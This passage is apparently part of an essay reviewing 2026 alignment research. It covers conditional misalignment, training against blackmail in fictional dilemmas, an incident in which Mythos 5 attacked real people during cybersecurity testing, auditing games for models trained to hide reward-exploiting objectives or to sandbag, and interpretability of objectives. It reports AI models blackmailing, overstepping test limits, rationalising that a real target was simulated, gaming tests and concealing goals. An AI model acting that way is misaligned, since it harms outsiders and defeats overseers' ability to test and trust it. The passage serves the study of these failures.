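Developers also train language models in stages, and again the last stage alone doesn't determine the result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then on the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents.

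Models can also behave the same on standard tests and differently elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. This can still happen when harmless examples are mixed into the training data, even if standard tests don't detect it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and scored as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

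The effect was stronger with insecure code. When such code made up 20 per cent of the training data, asking for the answer as a Python string led to misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time in GPT-4o and 31 per cent in GPT-4.1. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4 per cent in GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent in GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem. These are old models that researchers deliberately trained on harmful data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current products behave.

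Models may become misaligned without bad training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that further training on examples of good behaviour in one domain, such as privacy, made four models behave worse in that domain. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of misaligned answers about privacy reached 31.2 per cent, while broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase in misalignment.

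The model answered the same kind of question well when it wasn't about the sea, so lack of skill doesn't explain the fish result. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn "conditional personas", completely different characters that appear in response to minor cues. On that reading, the model has no single objective. It could also be described as having one objective with a condition attached, such as being helpful unless the subject is the sea. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so observing behaviour can't show which is right. Under either description, a test without the cue misses the problem.

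### Teaching the test and teaching the reasons

A developer who finds bad behaviour in a test can train the model on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied the effects of such training on the company's Claude models. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model has a goal and can pursue it by unethical means, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

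The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers, using instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. With these answers the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of 85 million tokens to about 1 per cent. The AI had refused the unethical option in both kinds of data, so its explanations of its values must have caused most of the further drop.

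But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it stops the test from revealing misbehaviour that mostly remains.

Training generalised better when the data consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a general audit of misbehaviour. The result depended on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step the rate was 19 per cent, barely below the starting point. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training on careful explanations of good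 conduct than for using the advice format.

Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Two released models show the same contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate in the tests was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas, scored zero. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the experiments.

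Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and lacked the software tools that the test scenarios provided. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs in stories behave. In one scenario, the model misbehaved significantly more often when it was given a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't affect the model's abilities, so this isn't a failure of skill. It is also hard to explain by a single wrong objective, which should have produced the same behaviour under any name.

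### Acting and answering

Asking a model what it would do is much easier than watching it work. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to how the model acts when it uses tools. It cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it carried out tasks as an agent.

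In a more detailed case from July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing its hacking abilities. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

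In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test.

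With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 samples in 25. So the summary did affect the model's behaviour, but an order had much more effect than facts about who would suffer.

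Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap.

Mythos 5 evidently could judge the situation correctly, but it may have failed to use that ability. Across the models, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding, on bad grounds, that the target was simulated. It did this more often than the same company's less capable models, and all the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found led to that same conclusion.

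That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the target was real and one would therefore expect bad arguments to favour the conclusion that it was simulated. A better test would be to replay a case with a simulated target and see whether the model ever argued badly that it was real.

The replay is consistent with a model that aims to finish its task and merely answers questions well. It is equally consistent with a model that has no single objective, where training shaped its answers to questions and its behaviour on long tasks separately. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have generalised less well to difficult long tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

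They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to attack an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
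| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 seems to have held back mostly because the attack was difficult. If so, it scored zero for lack of skill or opportunity, and it might attack where doing so was easier. This inference relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not show what produced their behaviour.

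The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. The newer models may have better objectives or may be better at recognising tests, which is the problem Santos-Grueiro describes.

GPT-6 Astra might have acted differently on a real network, because in 89 per cent of runs it described the results of its tools as fabricated in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence, because in the original incident Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.

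## Inspecting the internals of trained models for their objectives

Inspecting Mythos 5's internals might settle whether it has one objective or several, even though watching it attack its targets couldn't. Two systems that have acted alike so far can still differ inside. But most of the many things a network represents aren't objectives.

### Reading a representation and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Suppose they record the robot's activations while it works for many different users, and train a probe to predict how much each user values room B. If the probe works for new users, the activations contain that information. The robot may still not act on it, and may use it only to predict what users will say. A powerful probe can also compute the answer from cruder information in the activations, so success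 with a simple probe is better evidence that the network itself computed it.

Probes find only what investigators thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not require them to specify this in advance. It expresses each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large learned set. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. These names can be wrong. For example, in CoinRun's training levels, a feature that responds to coins would be active at the same moments as one that responds to the wall beside every coin, so an investigator would have to move the coin to tell them apart.

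Researchers also disagree about whether these features are the right things to look at. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that individual neurons are already mostly interpretable. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were interpretable, but he reports that ordinary architectural improvements made at least 99 per cent of them easy to interpret, with the same size and training data. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning.

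Interventions test whether a representation affects behaviour. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Suppose researchers think they have found where the robot stores the value 6 for room B, and they raise it to 12. The trip to B is now worth 10.8 and the trip to A 9, so the robot should go right in the hall and then left in the lobby. If someone locks the door to B, it should go to A. An alteration that merely made the robot turn right would pass the test in the hall but then take the robot into C.

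If the altered robot can still navigate and makes the right choices in floor plans that nobody used to find the representation, it is reasonable to conclude that the representation is part of an objective the robot uses. A successful probe or a plausible label is far from enough to support that conclusion.

### A language model's picture of a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, a text picture of a grid with walls and a marked goal square, and asked it to move to the goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across, and the text always showed the whole grid.

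The model did worse in larger grids and in ones with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. It was also less reliable when the grid contained a key that opened nothing. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A developer who watched the model only in grids where the key opened a door, which it solved every time, would have missed this behaviour.

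They then trained probes to predict what was in each square, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. A small neural network got about 70 per cent of squares right. On 11-by-11 grids it got 76 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred and often marked several squares as the goal, though the best single guess was on average within two steps of the true goal.

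The researchers used these maps to check whether a wrong move made sense given how the model represented the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations explain many of the failures, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. In that case, it resembles the robot with a bad map rather than the robot with a bad reward.

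The 58 per cent is weaker evidence for this reading than it appears. In open space, two of the four possible moves often lead towards any given square, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by luck. Checking the moves against maps decoded from unrelated runs would show how often this happens. The true grid also explained the model's moves slightly better overall, with 87 per cent of moves optimal in the true grid and 82.5 per cent in the decoded one. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal reversed this result, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because moving either left or right counts as correct if there is a candidate goal on each side of the agent.

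The interventions raise a more basic doubt about whether the model uses the map that the probes found. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when every layer was patched at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or just before the model outputs its move. The grid is always available in the prompt, so the model may not need the blurred map. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

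A probe also decoded the model's plans, predicting its next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards. But longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1 per cent, though that is a weak baseline if many routes contain long straight stretches.

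Even if the decoded map were perfect, it would be compatible with any goal, including avoiding the marked square. The prompt supplied the objective here, and nobody has yet shown which part of the network turns "this is the goal" into moves towards the marked square.

### Finding what somebody has hidden

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. They then held an auditing game, in which teams try to find what the organisers have planted without being told what it is. Three of the four teams detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, Taylor and colleagues hid models that deliberately underperform on tests of ability. Black-box access, which means sending text and reading the replies, was not enough to identify these models.

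So auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, but this evidence comes from only one model and four teams. The organisers could score the teams only because they had planted the objective themselves. A developer who audits a new model has nobody to confirm a finding, and must also consider that the model may have no hidden objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. After each investigation, Claude made ten guesses and succeeded if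 any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without access to the target's internals. It uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continues as raw text. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it for models that had learned more robustly not to confess. Steering the target towards honesty cut success to 22 per cent overall, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

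One reason for these weak results may be that a model's activations, like its actions, can be observed only in situations that someone has set up. Three of the five internal tools read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts involves a researcher from Anthropic, a model that flatters only those researchers may have normal-looking activations on all of them. None of the internal tools helped to find that behaviour. A black-box tool that had the model write the user's messages found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

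In another case, models were trained to hardcode the expected answers to coding tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, which pointed to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed it. In a third case, features about AI and regulation led the investigator to ask the model for its views on AI policy, and the answers confirmed its suspicion. Using these features raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

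These scores are weak evidence about false alarms, since every model had something hidden in it and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than objectives that emerge gradually. Most of the targets are habits of behaviour, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Identifying a habit like this doesn't require finding an objective.

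### Inside reward models

Reward models should be easier to inspect, since their output is a single number. The last step in a typical one is

r = w · h + b

where h is the network's final set of activations, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Each layer adds something to h, so one can split the reward exactly into a contribution from each part of the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, did this for two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs of responses. He then swapped the activations of each part between the better and the worse response, to see how much the reward really changed.

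The two rankings of importance had almost nothing in common. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork. The rankings can differ this much because later layers react to earlier ones. If one part adds 2 to the reward and a later part responds by subtracting 2, the first part has a contribution of 2, but removing it leaves the reward unchanged. So even an exact breakdown of a reward can fail to show what the reward depends on.

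The two models were similarly accurate on a small set of diagnostic comparisons (93.5 per cent for Skywork and 94.2 per cent for ArmoRM), but they also reached their judgements differently. In Skywork, half of the final gap between two responses had appeared only about 90 per cent of the way through the network, compared with 64 to 78 per cent in ArmoRM, depending on the kind of comparison. Some of this difference may arise because ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores, which Nadaf's method approximates with their average.

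Other papers use sparse autoencoders. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out features that separate preferred from rejected answers. For a test of truthfulness, the features it links to judging correctness have labels such as "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". A reward model that penalises falsehood and one that penalises jokes could agree on much of such a test but disagree about a comedy script. *SAFER* (2025) uses safety-related features to make targeted changes to the preference data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) learns its explanations from how a reward model reacts to altered responses, then uses them to build training data that counteracts biases.

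*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score comes from a small number of features. There is then no doubt that the score uses the features. The labels could still be wrong, and a developer would have to decide whether the features are the ones people care about.

The language model that a reward model starts from also affects what the reward model favours. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. The Llama models more strongly favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models words about relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained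 on the same preference data, the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for the Llama version and of "Love" for the Gemma version.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again. They traced it to the probabilities that the original language models give to these words. The same kind of inductive bias decides the value of room D. The preference data contained too little information about love and freedom, so each reward model kept much of the bias it started with. Scoring every token gives complete coverage only of one-word answers.

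### Two agents that solve the same maze

Networks also end up different when they start out much the same and only the training method changes. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents on a maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal. One used DQN, which learns how much return to expect from each action and picks the action with the highest. The other used PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The networks were identical except for their outputs, and both agents solved the maze.

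The researchers compared the activations for every pair of positions in the maze. DQN's activations were similar for positions that play the same role. For example, in a two-by-two grid with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, the other two corners are mirror images. Each is one step from the goal, but the best move is "right" from the top left and "up" from the bottom right. Bisimulation would treat these corners as different because it compares the same action in both states. PPO's activations were instead similar for positions with the same best action, however far they were from the goal.

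Overlap between the two groupings doesn't explain this, since about 30 per cent of all pairs share a best action and only 5 per cent of those also play the same role. The way the agents collect experience doesn't explain it either. A third method, SARSA, learns values as DQN does but learns from its own current behaviour as PPO does, and its representations resembled DQN's.

Agents that perform alike can differ internally in a way that is predictable from the training method. But the difference is in how they represent their situation, and it doesn't suggest that they have different objectives. A standard that required matching activations would fail at least one of them without good reason.

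The difference may still matter for transfer between games. Training on one Atari game mostly helped DQN with the next, but mostly had no effect on PPO or set it back. DQN's clear failure was in going from *Space Invaders* to *Pong*, where the direction of the symmetry changes. Halvagal and colleagues ran each experiment only three times and describe their finding as a correlation. To test for causation, they would need to train PPO to represent the symmetries and see whether it then transfers better.

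Representations can even change with the wording of a task. The researchers described the maze to Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, in several formats. In every format, positions with the same best move had similar activations. When the prompt drew the maze as a tree, the activations also grouped positions by their role, beyond what their depth in the maze would explain. This additional grouping was absent when the prompt listed the same connections as pairs. The result of comparing a model's internals with an intended structure may therefore depend on the prompt.

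### What it would take for two objectives to match

Rajcic and Søgaard treat the variety of possible mechanisms as a reason not to judge goals by internal structure. That variety does rule out comparing weights or activations directly, but two networks can still match if someone states how to translate one into the other. Suppose one robot stores 10, 6 and 0 for the three rooms and picks the highest number, while another stores 0, 4 and 10 and picks the lowest. Subtracting each of the second robot's numbers from 10 gives the first robot's numbers, so the objectives are the same.

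Sometimes a translation works in only one direction. An ideal network trained with DQN would hold the correct return Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. Anyone who knows the dynamics can recover the reward from these numbers:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In the building, going left in the hall has a return of 9 and the corridor is worth 10, so the reward for that step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Going left in the lobby gives 6, which is the reward for room B. A network that stores only the best turn in each state has "left" for the hall and "left" for the lobby. No translation can extract the 6 from that, because a reward of 1 for B would have produced the same turns. The two networks drive the robot identically in this building, but only the first contains enough to say what the robot should do when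 the corridor starts to lead to C half the time.

Christian and colleagues apply this kind of translation to language models. Under the formula for training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. The implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared. This method compares the rewards implied by the models' outputs, which is often the comparison a developer needs, but it doesn't show whether the two networks compute their answers in similar ways.

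A flexible enough translation will match anything. The robot with the A, C, B reward stores 10, 0 and 6, and a rule that swaps the last two numbers turns this into the user's ranking. Clarke's collections of brain states depend on the same freedom. So investigators have to fix the translation before they test it, then use it to predict something new. They might work out the translation using one set of floor plans, change the stored number that supposedly means "B is worth 6", and check whether the robot's choices in another set change as predicted. If they allowed the swap, they would predict that raising the last number makes B more attractive, but the robot would go to C instead.

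That test uses behaviour and covers only the situations the investigators try. Unlike watching an unaltered robot, intervening once can show how the robot would choose if it valued the rooms differently, even in a building where it otherwise always goes to A.

### Whether training reaches every context

A match between a model's internals and the intended objective in one context may not hold in another. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, an inspector who finds the intended values at work in ordinary conversation can't assume that the same representations govern the model's behaviour during a long task with software tools.

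Lindsey's claim is more pessimistic than Anthropic's May results suggested, since training on explanations and on descriptions of Claude's character carried over to very different tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods also generalised to a held-out benchmark, simulated conversations and models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured these failures, while Lindsey's claim is about attempts to shape a whole character, for which a developer can't list the relevant contexts in advance.

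Lindsey also says that inspecting internals is becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Yet his team has shifted from its original aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms to detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of particular incidents. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Detecting bad behaviour requires a signal that reliably accompanies it, which is a much weaker requirement than showing that a model's whole objective matches the intended one.
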